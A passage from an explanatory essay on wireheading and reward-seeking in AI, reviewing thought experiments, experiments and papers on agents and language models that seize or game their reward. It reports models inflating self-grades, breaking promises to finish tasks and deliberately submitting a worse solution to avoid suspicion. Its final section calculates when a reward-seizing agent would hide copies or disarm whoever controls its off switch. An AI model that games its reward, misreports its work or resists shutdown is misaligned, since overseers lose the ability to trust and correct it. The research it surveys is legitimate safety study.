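where a sets the speed of learning. Suppose p starts at 1%, reasoning about reward succeeds 80% of the time, and ordinary reasoning succeeds 60% of the time. With a = 1, reasoning about reward takes about 23 units of time to reach half of all attempts. In the full model the success rates improve with practice, and ordinary reasoning gets 99% of the practice at the beginning, so it may catch up first. The takeover then stalls.

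Now suppose the AI trains on ten kinds of task at once, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over perfectly between them. The 23 units shrink to 2.3, so ordinary skills that don't carry over have only a tenth of the time to catch up. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the tasks became more diverse, provided that it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as ordinary skills did. With enough diversity, it became dominant even when it started out very rare.

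No one has yet checked the model's assumptions against a real training run, and the post warns readers not to take its details seriously. One commenter thought the model should include a penalty for reasoning about reward. Time spent thinking about the grader may be wasted if an AI has to be good at the ordinary task anyway.

The result is also weaker evidence about wireheading than it might appear, because premise (1) requires the agent to want the internal state for its own sake. Under the post's definition, an AI is a reward-seeker even if it wants reward only as a means to something else, and "reward" may be what the grader would like to see rather than the number in a memory cell.

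### The button and the wire

The same disagreement came up in a debate about agents that never stop learning. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, predicted that future AI systems would learn mainly from their own experience. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of such systems, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He stresses that the agents he has in mind judge a plan they haven't yet carried out with their value function, not their reward function. The reward function updates the value function only afterwards, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

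In the discussion under the post, Byrnes imagined an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. He expects the agent to want the button pressed, and to seize control of it if it can. The agent could get the same reward by breaking open the wall and shorting the button's wire, but Byrnes doesn't think it would necessarily want to. Even if it understands the mechanism perfectly and keeps similar buttons for its own projects, its learned value function rates pressing the button as good. Breaking the wall would destroy the thing it values most and make it stop caring about buttons.

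One commenter argued that it would take remarkable luck to build an agent that cares about the actual reward button, because its intelligence would have to fall within a narrow range. A stupid agent would be happy watching videos of the button being pressed, because they look just like the real thing. A somewhat cleverer one would care about the button itself. An agent slightly more intelligent than that would notice the wire and follow it to its own reward circuit.

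Byrnes replied that the agent loses interest in the video because watching it brings no reward, not because the agent is intelligent. Its value function then assigns the video a lower value. He compared this to a woman with depression who puts on the jazz she has always loved, gets nothing from it, and turns it off. The wire is different because shorting it does bring reward. If the agent ever shorted the wire, it would want to do so again, but until then its value function has not learned to favour the wire.

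This answers the commenter's claim about intelligence, but the kind of learning that turns the agent away from the video can also push it towards the wire. Suppose the wire sometimes comes loose, so that pressing the button brings no reward. The agent will learn that a press is worth little unless the wire is live. If a fault in the wall then sets off the reward when nobody has touched the button, it will learn that the button isn't needed either. Each such accident moves the agent's values closer to the reward itself, without making the agent any cleverer. Byrnes similarly warns in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that continued learning tends to fit an agent's motives too closely to the reward function, including its errors. His example is an agent that gets reward from human feedback and forces people to give it good marks.

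So how far the agent moves from wanting the video to wanting the button, and then the wire, depends on which of them have occurred separately in its experience. The commenter is right that nothing keeps it at the button permanently, but Byrnes is right that just thinking about the wire won't make the agent want it, unless its value function happens to extend some of the button's value to the wire.

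### The mathematician's pill

The commenter had begun by arguing that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel as if she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. Yet her brain learned what to want partly through reward, so some ordinary learning process must be able to produce an agent that turns down fake success.

Byrnes guessed that nobody is born wanting to prove the conjecture. He suggested that the ambition comes from two inborn rewards, one for satisfying curiosity and one for being liked and admired. He then split the offer into four and predicted how a mathematician would respond to each.

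| Offer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| A pill that leads her to really work out something important to her and win the admiration of people she respects, but not to prove the hypothesis | Yes, since she will probably solve some other good problem |
| A pill that gives her a false memory of the proof | No |
| A pill that gives her the same good feeling with no discovery or admiration behind it | No, because it sounds like cocaine |
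| The proof itself, whispered to her in secret so that she can take the credit | Yes, for some people |

These are guesses about an imaginary mathematician, and they resemble Yudkowsky's refusal of a pill for the joy of scientific discovery. They are still useful because the cocaine-like pill separates the reward from what normally produces it. Byrnes thinks reward shaped all her ambitions, but he still expects her to refuse the pill because she wants discovery and admiration, which have preceded reward throughout her life.

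The commenter illustrated what this implies about choice with an example of two buttons. One makes a rabbit vanish painlessly, the other makes it vanish in pain, and both then make you forget what happened. You will feel the same afterwards whichever you press, but the thought of the second button is horrible now, so you press the first. Byrnes agreed that people often choose this way. An idea seems good or bad when it comes to mind, and a forecast of one's own later feelings is only one possible reason.

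The commenter still doubted that an individual's learning from reward could explain such choices. Nobody can learn by trial and error in a world where any mistake is fatal, so the commenter thought that people's concern for the real world must come from evolution and from imitating others. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through reward. For example, people inherit a fear of heights, and through that fear they learn to avoid cliffs in flexible ways. If the commenter is right, designers will have to make an artificial agent care about the world by some means other than its own rewards. On Byrnes's view, a suitable reward function might be enough, though he says that nobody yet knows how to write one.

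Another participant thought it fairly plausible that people would want to wirehead after enough reflection. This person held back for now because they were uncertain about what is valuable, and because they might have a longer and better experience later with more resources. Both reasons might disappear one day, and that possibility is worth taking seriously. But this reasoning treats wireheading as the default, to be chosen unless there is a reason against it. The mathematician could just as well treat discovery as the default and ask what reason she has to abandon it.

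### Foreseeing the shortcut and stumbling on it

Whether the litter robot comes to prefer the button could depend on the order of events. Suppose it has binned four cans and works out what the button does. Its value function gives 0.94 to holding a can over the bin and 0 to standing at the button, so it stays with the cans. Now suppose it backs into the button by accident and holds it down. It receives 10, and the update rule raises its estimate for the button from 0 to 5. From then on, its estimate for the button is higher than its estimate for the bin, and a second press raises the button's estimate to 7.5.

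Both robots end up with correct beliefs about the button. The robot that foresaw the reward judged it by values learned from cans. The other stumbled on the reward, which changed its values before it could judge anything. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a more general pattern of this kind, "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first.

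A person who declines to try an addictive drug is in the same position as the robot that foresaw the button. She may believe that the drug would feel wonderful and leave her wanting more, but she refuses because she cares about her work and her children now and can see that the drug would make her care about them less. Byrnes gives a more fanciful example in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, Byrnes would not make himself believe that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon, because he likes the moon itself. The same page includes the reply that humans fail at this all the time.

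People do try drugs, and some of these failures show what foresight requires. They try them because they are curious, drunk or among friends who are doing it, or because they underestimate how much the drug will change them. The woman has also watched it happen to others, an advantage that a learning agent may lack. An agent alone with its button has to work out the danger from its understanding of its own training.

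Random exploration is a further difficulty, because many training methods make an agent occasionally act at random so that it discovers things it would never have chosen. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing the button at each step, its chance of getting through 100,000 steps without a press is about 1 in 22,000. The woman is not made to inject heroin at random, so to be as safe as she is, the robot would have to avoid the button in its random actions as well as its planned ones.

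In his essay, Turner recommends keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. This helps only if the AI has acquired values worth protecting by then. An agent that wanted very little would have no reason to refuse to press the button, and one that had learned to push cans under rugs would refuse in order to protect that habit.

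An agent that finds a shortcut to reward doesn't always lose its earlier desires. Byrnes points out that some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and that some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effects. They have learned to want the reward, but they still want the things they are losing to it, and in a calm moment they change the reward to suit those older desires. The pain patient who asked her family to hide her stimulator was attempting something similar.

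## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Experimenters have built agents with something much like a reward button. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave small game-playing agents a set of artificial needs and one action that reset every need to zero. The agents didn't have to search for this action, because an untrained agent choosing at random among its seven actions would reset its needs about once every seven steps.

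The agents also had a task. In a maze called DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, while seeing only a small patch of the maze at a time. If it reaches the goal at step t, its reward is 1 − 0.9t/640, which is nearly 1 for a quick solution. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards to guide it. Metoyer's needs serve this purpose. Like hunger, all three grow with every step. One falls a little when the agent sees something new, another when it picks up an object, and the third when it opens a door.

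Metoyer trained agents on a maze in 80 runs with a working reset action and 80 matching runs without one. The agents learned to solve the maze in 71 of the runs without the reset, but in only 2 of the runs with it. On a second maze, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

Given an easy way to reset their needs, the agents apparently began to ignore the maze. Doing so was not their best option, even by the reward they were training on, so their behaviour only appears to illustrate premise (3) of the efficiency argument, that an agent will take the easier route to the state it wants.

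### Why solving the maze still paid more

Metoyer combines the three needs into a single number, the drive, by squaring each need and adding up the squares. Every need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent's reward from its needs is the amount by which the drive falls, or a penalty if the drive rises. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D_T is the drive after the last step, the rewards for an episode add up to

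(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

All the terms between the first and the last cancel. The drive is a sum of squares, so D_T can't be negative, and the total can't exceed 0.75. Resetting the needs changes some of the middle terms, but they still cancel. An agent gains nothing by resetting them a hundred times, because each later reset only recovers what the agent lost while its needs were growing. Discounting doesn't raise the cap either, because the growth always comes before the relief and so counts for slightly more.

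An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75. Another agent could reset its needs once and then walk to the goal by a typical shortest route of 17 steps. It would earn 0.75 for the reset and about 0.97 for reaching the goal, minus a few hundredths as its needs grow back, for a total of about 1.7 before discounting.

To check that this holds more widely, Metoyer computed the shortest solutions for 200 random layouts of each maze and replayed them with the needs switched on. Wherever agents had trained with the reset, the best route found used it once or twice on the way to the goal and earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents earned only 0.69 to 0.72 in DoorKey, less than half of what they could have earned by resetting their needs and then reaching the goal.

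When the needs grew slowly, the agents used the reset on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on a technical setting, which is less often than if they had chosen actions at random. Their overall behaviour stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes.

Metoyer suggests that the reset makes random behaviour too comfortable. An agent acting at random for 640 steps presses it about 91 times, which would keep its needs low and earn it nearly the whole 0.75 without any skill. Because relief is constant and the reward for reaching the goal is very rare, the goal may have little effect on what the agent learns. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation directly, but the training records fit it. Of the 77 runs in which agents reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before declining, so most of these agents had no skill to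 abandon.

### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then charged agents for each use of the reset, taking the price out of their task reward.

| Price per reset | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset, the agents learned the task in all 20 runs, although more slowly than they would have without a reset. This surprised Metoyer, who had recorded a prediction of only 3 successes. On a simplified version of the maze, any penalty above about 0.011 would make an ideal agent give up the reset. The reset adds little for such an agent because picking up the key and opening the door relieve most of its needs anyway.

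The agents that faced no penalty failed to learn which behaviour would have brought the most reward. A better learner would have gone on to solve the maze, so in this experiment greater capability would have led the agent back to its task, contrary to premise (4). However, this depends on the experiment's design, because the reset couldn't deliver the reward for reaching the goal. If it had delivered that reward too, the ideal agent would have had no reason to look for the key.

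Agents without the reset could also get stuck in habits that reduced their reward. When the needs grew quickly, many of these agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which satisfied their need to grasp things but left their other needs unmet. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the agents really did pick up the key. Some of them lost between 1.27 and 1.54 in reward from their needs over an episode, and would have lost less by meeting their other needs too.

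The experiments cover two small mazes and one widely used learning algorithm, PPO. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the agents' problem was that they kept acting randomly. The calculation of the best routes also assumes that an agent can see the whole maze. Still, the result gives designers a reason to doubt that a bounded reward will protect them, since a real learner may neglect the task even when the bound removes an ideal agent's reason to do so.

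### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly use a language model's judgement of its own answers during training, which gives the model a shortcut to reward. Carson Denison and colleagues had already found in 2024 that language models trained in settings they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work is its reward.

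The paper begins with a short proof. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent can always get a reward of 1 without doing the task. If doing the task earns at most r, with r less than 1, the agent gains at least 1 − r by cheating now. It loses nothing later, because it can cheat again at every step. For example, if r is 0.8, cheating is better by at least 0.2. Unlike Metoyer's agents, this agent has no separate task reward to miss, so cheating is its best policy.

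Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. They compared three arrangements. In "Control", the model answered and an outside measure set its reward. In "Honest", the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward. In "Selfgrade", the model's grade set the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade models saw the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade set the reward.

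The effect was largest for summaries. Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while the outside score for its summaries stayed around 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure "grade inflation" as the model's own grade minus the outside score. For summaries, grade inflation was 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest.

The 0.55 shows that the models graded themselves generously even when higher grades earned them nothing. Some of this may come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low ROUGE score, so a model that gives itself a higher grade isn't necessarily overconfident. The additional 0.37 when the grade controlled the reward is more informative, though some of it probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades, since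 Llama's outside score was lower under Selfgrade than under Control.

This supports premise (2) for language models, at least when the designers give the model control of its reward. Writing a high grade is far less work than writing a good summary. The experiment is a weaker test of premise (3), because the Selfgrade models' reward didn't depend on the summary, so they never had to choose between a better summary and more reward.

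The experiment also doesn't show that the models wanted reward. As Turner's argument would suggest, training can turn generous marking into a habit even if the model doesn't know that its grades matter. The models already gave plenty of high grades, which training could reinforce. The litter robot had never touched the button, so there was no button-pressing to reinforce and it could go on collecting cans.

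Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that they can add together. A simpler explanation is that the model could already add single digits and training gave it no incentive to stop. Either way, it kept doing the arithmetic despite having unlimited access to its reward, contrary to what premise (4) would lead us to expect.

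Separating grades from reward largely solved the problem for these models, but Africa and Ting doubt that it will always be enough. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades to persuade people to deploy it, even if the grades had no effect on its training. This would be close to the opposite of wireheading, because the model would be using a false report to achieve something in the world.

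### Language models in small worlds

A model can also raise its apparent score by changing what it sees. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test games from 2017, into text games that language models could play. Some of the games have two scores, an observed reward that the player sees and a hidden reward that measures how well the player did what the designers wanted.

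In *Tomato Watering*, the player is supposed to water tomatoes, but one square acts as a small delusion box by making every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41, which suggests that it was gaining reward from tomatoes that only looked watered. One version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently didn't use the square. No model came near the maximum observed reward of about 55, so even GPT-5-mini was inefficient at wireheading.

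The games' results are hard to interpret because the prompts didn't tell the models what they were supposed to achieve. A model that doesn't know it should water tomatoes hasn't shown that it prefers fake watering. Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of instructions by telling the same Qwen model to complete laps in a boat-racing game, and its average hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Another version, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48.42 without any instructions, so the missing instructions explain only part of the failure.

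Good scores can be misleading too. In a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward because it mistook the square that interrupts it for an object to collect. After the game shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked up the object.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on some of the games by rewarding the observed score. The observed score improved, but the hidden score did not, and sometimes got worse. They think the models were competent enough at the start to quickly find a fairly rewarding strategy, and stuck with it before discovering a safer one. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, never settled on a strategy. A perfect learner would reach the goal in Metoyer's mazes, but in at least one of Çağatan and Zhao's games it would adopt the unsafe strategy, because that strategy earns more of the reward used in training.

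### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

To find out whether a model is aiming at reward, an experimenter has to separate what the grader rewards from what people want. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

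Højmark and colleagues had a language model write thousands of fake documents for each belief, including memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained the test models further on them. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models tend to recognise such statements as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward this. The documents described what graders and other people prefer but did not show AI models acting on those preferences, because a model might then simply have copied the behaviour.

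Most of the beliefs concerned trivial points of programming style. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

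where R is the share of programs in which the model uses comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

The documents have to set the two preferences against each other. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preference at a time, and the models assumed that everyone else shared it. A model might then write comprehensions to please users, because it had guessed that users want whatever the grader rewards.

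To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. But on three other kinds of task, its results showed the user-pleasing version slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it is safer to use the method to compare versions of a model than to treat its results as absolute measurements.

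Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four copies saved at different stages of training for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This training aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later copies were more inclined to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, how much the copies followed one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later copies had simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear in some tests but weak or mixed in others, and the researchers don't know why.

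A further experiment tested honesty, a more serious matter than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, even though it could not complete its task without that tool. One set of documents presented the grader as rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

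| Saved copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that graders reward finished tasks didn't make it dishonest. But the opposite belief made it keep its promise in nearly every case, even though the documents said the leadership preferred it to finish the task. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The late copy also responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader in a second test, where avoiding bad consequences required falsifying a regulatory report.

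Training a model to cheat on its tests had a similar effect. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a copy that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller increase, from 2 points to 15.

These results are the best experimental support so far for the prediction that training on many tasks can teach a model to reason about what will get it rewarded. They come mainly from coding tasks, where tests and scores are obvious and reward-seeking is probably strongest. The fake documents might also have made the grader more memorable, even though their length and tone were balanced.

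### Why pleasing a grader is not yet wireheading

The models that chose a style to suit the grader were like a student who writes short sentences because she has learned that her examiner likes them. She is aiming at a good mark, but she still has to write the essay. Wireheading would instead be like breaking into the office and changing the mark in the register.

The models in these tests also received no reward for the styles they chose. Their choices depended on what they believed about a judge, who might not have been present. This differs considerably from premise (1), on which the agent ultimately wants an internal state. A model might want the grader's approval in the way that some people want other people's respect, which is a desire about someone else's opinion. It would then have no reason to prefer a forged mark that left the grader unimpressed.

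Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might please its grader only to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. Their method can't distinguish this from a terminal goal of approval, because in both cases the model does what it predicts the grader will reward. The efficiency argument requires a model whose terminal goal is the reward signal itself, not the grader's good opinion of its work.

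Pleasing a grader also requires continued effort. The late copy of o3 broke its promise to finish a programming task, and it would have failed if its program hadn't worked. Such an agent may be dangerous, but it still pursues results in the world.

It may still be a short step from pleasing a grader to controlling it. Højmark and colleagues report that copies of o3 searched for grading scripts and read them in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reading the grading script or the answers is cheating, but it doesn't change how the work is marked. To test whether a model would go further, an experimenter could let it write its own mark while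 the real grader still judges the work, and see whether it tries to improve the mark or the work.

### Inputs that models prefer to almost anything

The efficiency argument was originally about feelings, not high scores. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure something closer to pleasure, which they call "functional wellbeing". They mean that a system behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious.

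Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review by a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, describes how they measured it. They showed a language model two transcripts of conversations, laid out as though the model itself had taken part, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then gave each conversation a score that best explained the model's choices. The scores follow an old method from psychology in which each option has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

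Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a friendly conversation has an average value of 1 and an insulting one has −1, and both have a spread of 1, the model should pick the friendly one about 92% of the time.

Ren and colleagues studied 56 models. The models' choices were reasonably consistent, and more so in larger models. Creative work scored well, while users' attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules scored badly. Models also tried to end bad conversations when they could. Ren and colleagues separately asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. These ratings correlated only moderately with the choices, averaging 0.47 across 42 models, but the agreement was better in larger models.

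Researchers at the Center for AI Safety searched for "euphorics", inputs that a model prefers as strongly as possible. They used reinforcement learning to produce text that a model would choose over alternatives in hypothetical comparisons. The example on the center's *AI Wellbeing* page, made for a version of Qwen, describes sunlight through leaves, the smell of bread, a cup of tea and a loved one's hand. In some contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Other euphorics were images that look like noise to people but that models described as kittens, pandas or a laughing baby.

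This seems to be what premises (1) and (3) predict, since the models chose a pleasant input over something of great value in the world. But no life was at stake, and a model that picks a letter in a made-up comparison may choose differently when it can act. The search also selected text that won comparisons, so it could have found wording that exploits a quirk in how the model chooses without revealing what the model wants. The text describes a person's afternoon, with bare feet in the grass. A language model has no body, but it may have learned from human writing that such afternoons are happy.

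Repeated choice would be a better test, because a model could get what it picked and then pick it again. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *AI Wellbeing* reports that euphorics can cause "strong and repetitive drug-seeking behavior", but it gives no figures. The comparison with the rats is apt, and both findings have the same main weakness, which is that returning to an option measures wanting and may reveal little about liking.

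Euphorics also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their answers sound more cheerful, although Ren and colleagues had optimised the euphorics only to win comparisons. They take this as evidence that the different measures reflect something shared. They also report that euphorics didn't reduce the models' capabilities, which counts somewhat against premise (4). The evidence is limited, because a model that answers whatever question it gets may have no opportunity to show that it has lost interest in anything.

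### Whether such preferences are evidence of feeling

Williams doubts that these studies have found pleasure and displeasure even in the functional sense, which leaves consciousness aside. He argues that researchers haven't yet tested important parts of what pleasure does in a mind, and that their methods don't distinguish pleasure from several similar things.

A model's consistent choices might reflect preferences without any pleasure behind them, just as a person can prefer a fair tax system to an unfair one without getting pleasure from the thought. The model might also be judging which conversation was better, working out how an assistant would be expected to feel, or playing the part of a cheerful assistant who dislikes insults. These possibilities are hard to exclude because the test question asks the model about experiences it never had. Somebody inserted the transcripts, and a model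 could answer as readily as a reader who is asked which of two characters had the nicer day.

Ren and colleagues also examined the internal activity of twelve of the models. They could predict a model's choices from this activity with 82.9% accuracy, nearly as well as scores fitted to the choices themselves, which reached 84.6%. They conclude that the preferences aren't merely a feature of the text that models produce. This is reasonable, but a model that was only judging which conversation was nicer would also have to store that judgement internally.

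In a study that Williams also reviews, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about characters with various emotions, and found a pattern for each emotion. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail people and to reward-hack, so these patterns affect its behaviour. But the model used the same patterns for its own character, for the user and for people in stories, so an active desperation pattern is poor evidence that the model itself is desperate.

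Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measuring such states. They propose to accept a claim about a model's welfare only if several measures agree and the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A model trained to be more or less content should also still differ from the original when both are given the same preceding conversation. This last test would identify a model that is merely continuing the mood of the text.

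Ren and colleagues' results partly show the agreement that Jhaveri and colleagues ask for, especially in larger models. But a model with stable preferences about its conversations could pass all of these tests without having anything like pleasure. Jhaveri and colleagues can accept that, because they want to predict and shape what models do, whatever the models' moral status. Finding out whether a euphoric gives a model pleasure, as a rose gives a person pleasure, would require evidence that separates enjoying an input from choosing it. The rats' facial reactions provided that kind of evidence for sugar.

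## Whether an agent that controls its own reward would leave the world alone

Premise (4) of the efficiency argument is that an agent which can produce the feeling or the reward at will wants nothing more from the world. This is true of some agents, but an agent that cares about its future reward has a reason to stop anyone from taking it away. If the premise were true of every agent, it would be good news for people worried about powerful AI. A gardening robot that had overwritten its reward register, for example, would stop working, and the only harm would be an untended garden.

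### The case for expecting it to stop

In the forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a newcomer to the field asks why a superintelligent AI rewarded for each paperclip would turn the whole world into paperclips, as in the familiar story, when it could simply increase the reward number itself. On this view, most advanced AIs would "brick" themselves: they would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else. Developers could put safeguards around the reward, but these would get flimsier as the agent got smarter.

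Joscha Bach, a researcher on artificial minds, calls a similar idea the "Lebowski theorem". It holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. David Manheim has used it to argue that hackable rewards act as a safety valve. He thinks an unsafe AI is far more likely to tamper with its reward than to find an indirect way to raise it by acting on the world. An AI that can already tamper with its reward has no need to become more intelligent, so it may never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. His claim is mostly that, during training, an AI would become able to cheat before it became able to take over.

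Manheim suspects that moderate progress in AI safety could be more dangerous than very little, though he calls this the most speculative part of his argument. He reasons that when researchers make the reward harder to reach, an AI needs more intelligence before it can cheat, so one that eventually gets past their defences will be more capable than one that cheated early.

The valve would delay a dangerous AI without preventing it, because developers want AIs that do useful work. They would switch off an AI that had made itself useless, change the design and try again, perhaps within weeks. They would also learn to protect the reward for commercial reasons, even if safety researchers did not work on the problem. Manheim's argument also assumes premise (4), because tampering is safe only if the AI does no harm afterwards.

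### Protecting the supply

Bostrom rejects premise (4) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he expects many AI projects to fail in benign ways but worries about "malignant" failures, which only a very capable system could cause. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these failures, defines them as failures that involve human extinction and discusses wireheading as one of them.

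An agent that controls its own reward might not leave the world alone, because of a problem Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns much of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal. According to a chapter summary of *Superintelligence*, he compares such an AI to a junkie, who always acts to secure a continuous supply of his drug. A junkie may have no interest in his job or his friends, but he is very interested in his dealer, his money and the police. The pain patient who tampered with her stimulator and demanded it back from her family was similarly interested in whatever affected her access to it.

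Even a goal that sounds easy to complete can give an AI a reason to keep acting. The reading-group guide gives Bostrom's example of an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become slightly more certain that there are ten, and this is always worth more to it than stopping. It might count them again, build better instruments for counting them, and check those instruments. Likewise, an AI whose reward is at the maximum can always make it slightly more likely that the reward will stay there.

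Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion in the second half of their paper on the delusion box. They added "mortality", which means that the environment can read and write the agent's program. The reward-seeking agent can still use the box to set its reward to the maximum at every step. The environment can then affect its total reward only by destroying or altering the program that collects it. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, this agent behaves exactly like one whose sole task is to survive, which here means keeping its code intact.

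The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group guide, thinks that stories about AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He is right that being smart is different from wanting something. But to have a reason to resist deletion, Ring and Orseau's agent only has to prefer more reward to less and foresee that it will get none after somebody deletes it, which doesn't require a lust for power.

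### How much a longer life is worth

Suppose an agent has seized its reward and receives R at every step until someone shuts it down. Let p be the chance of a shutdown after each step, and let γ again be the discount factor. The expected total is

R + γ(1 − p)R + γ²(1 − p)²R + … = R / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a reward of R = 1 per step, a 1% chance of shutdown per step and no discounting (γ = 1), the agent's expected total reward is 1/0.01 = 100. If the agent can cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1%, perhaps by hiding copies of itself, the total rises to 1,000, so it would give up as much as 900 in reward for that reduction.

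With γ = 0.9, the totals are only about 9.2 and 9.9, because even an agent that could never die would expect at most 10. The agent would give up less than one step's reward for the same protection, so it has little motive left to seek it.

Even a weak motive may lead the agent to protect itself if doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Ring and Orseau's agent can still act while the box supplies its reward, so it could build defences without losing any. Risk is more likely to deter it. Suppose it can try to disarm the people who control the off switch. If it succeeds, the chance of shutdown falls at once from 1% to 0.1%. If it fails, they shut it down immediately. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than the agent's expected total reward at a 1% chance of shutdown divided by its expected total reward at 0.1%.

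| Discount factor | Expected total at 1% risk | Expected total at 0.1% risk | Chance of success that justifies the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 1,000 | Above 10% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | Above 18% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | Above 55% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | Above 93% |
| 0 (only the present step counts) | 1 | 1 | Never |

An agent that doesn't discount would gamble its existence on a one-in-five chance of winning, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would need to be almost certain. But a very capable agent might be almost certain, so discounting gives less protection as the agent's abilities grow. The length of a step also matters, because a factor of 0.9 makes an agent look roughly ten steps ahead, which is ten seconds for a robot that acts once a second and ten years for one that plans a year at a time.

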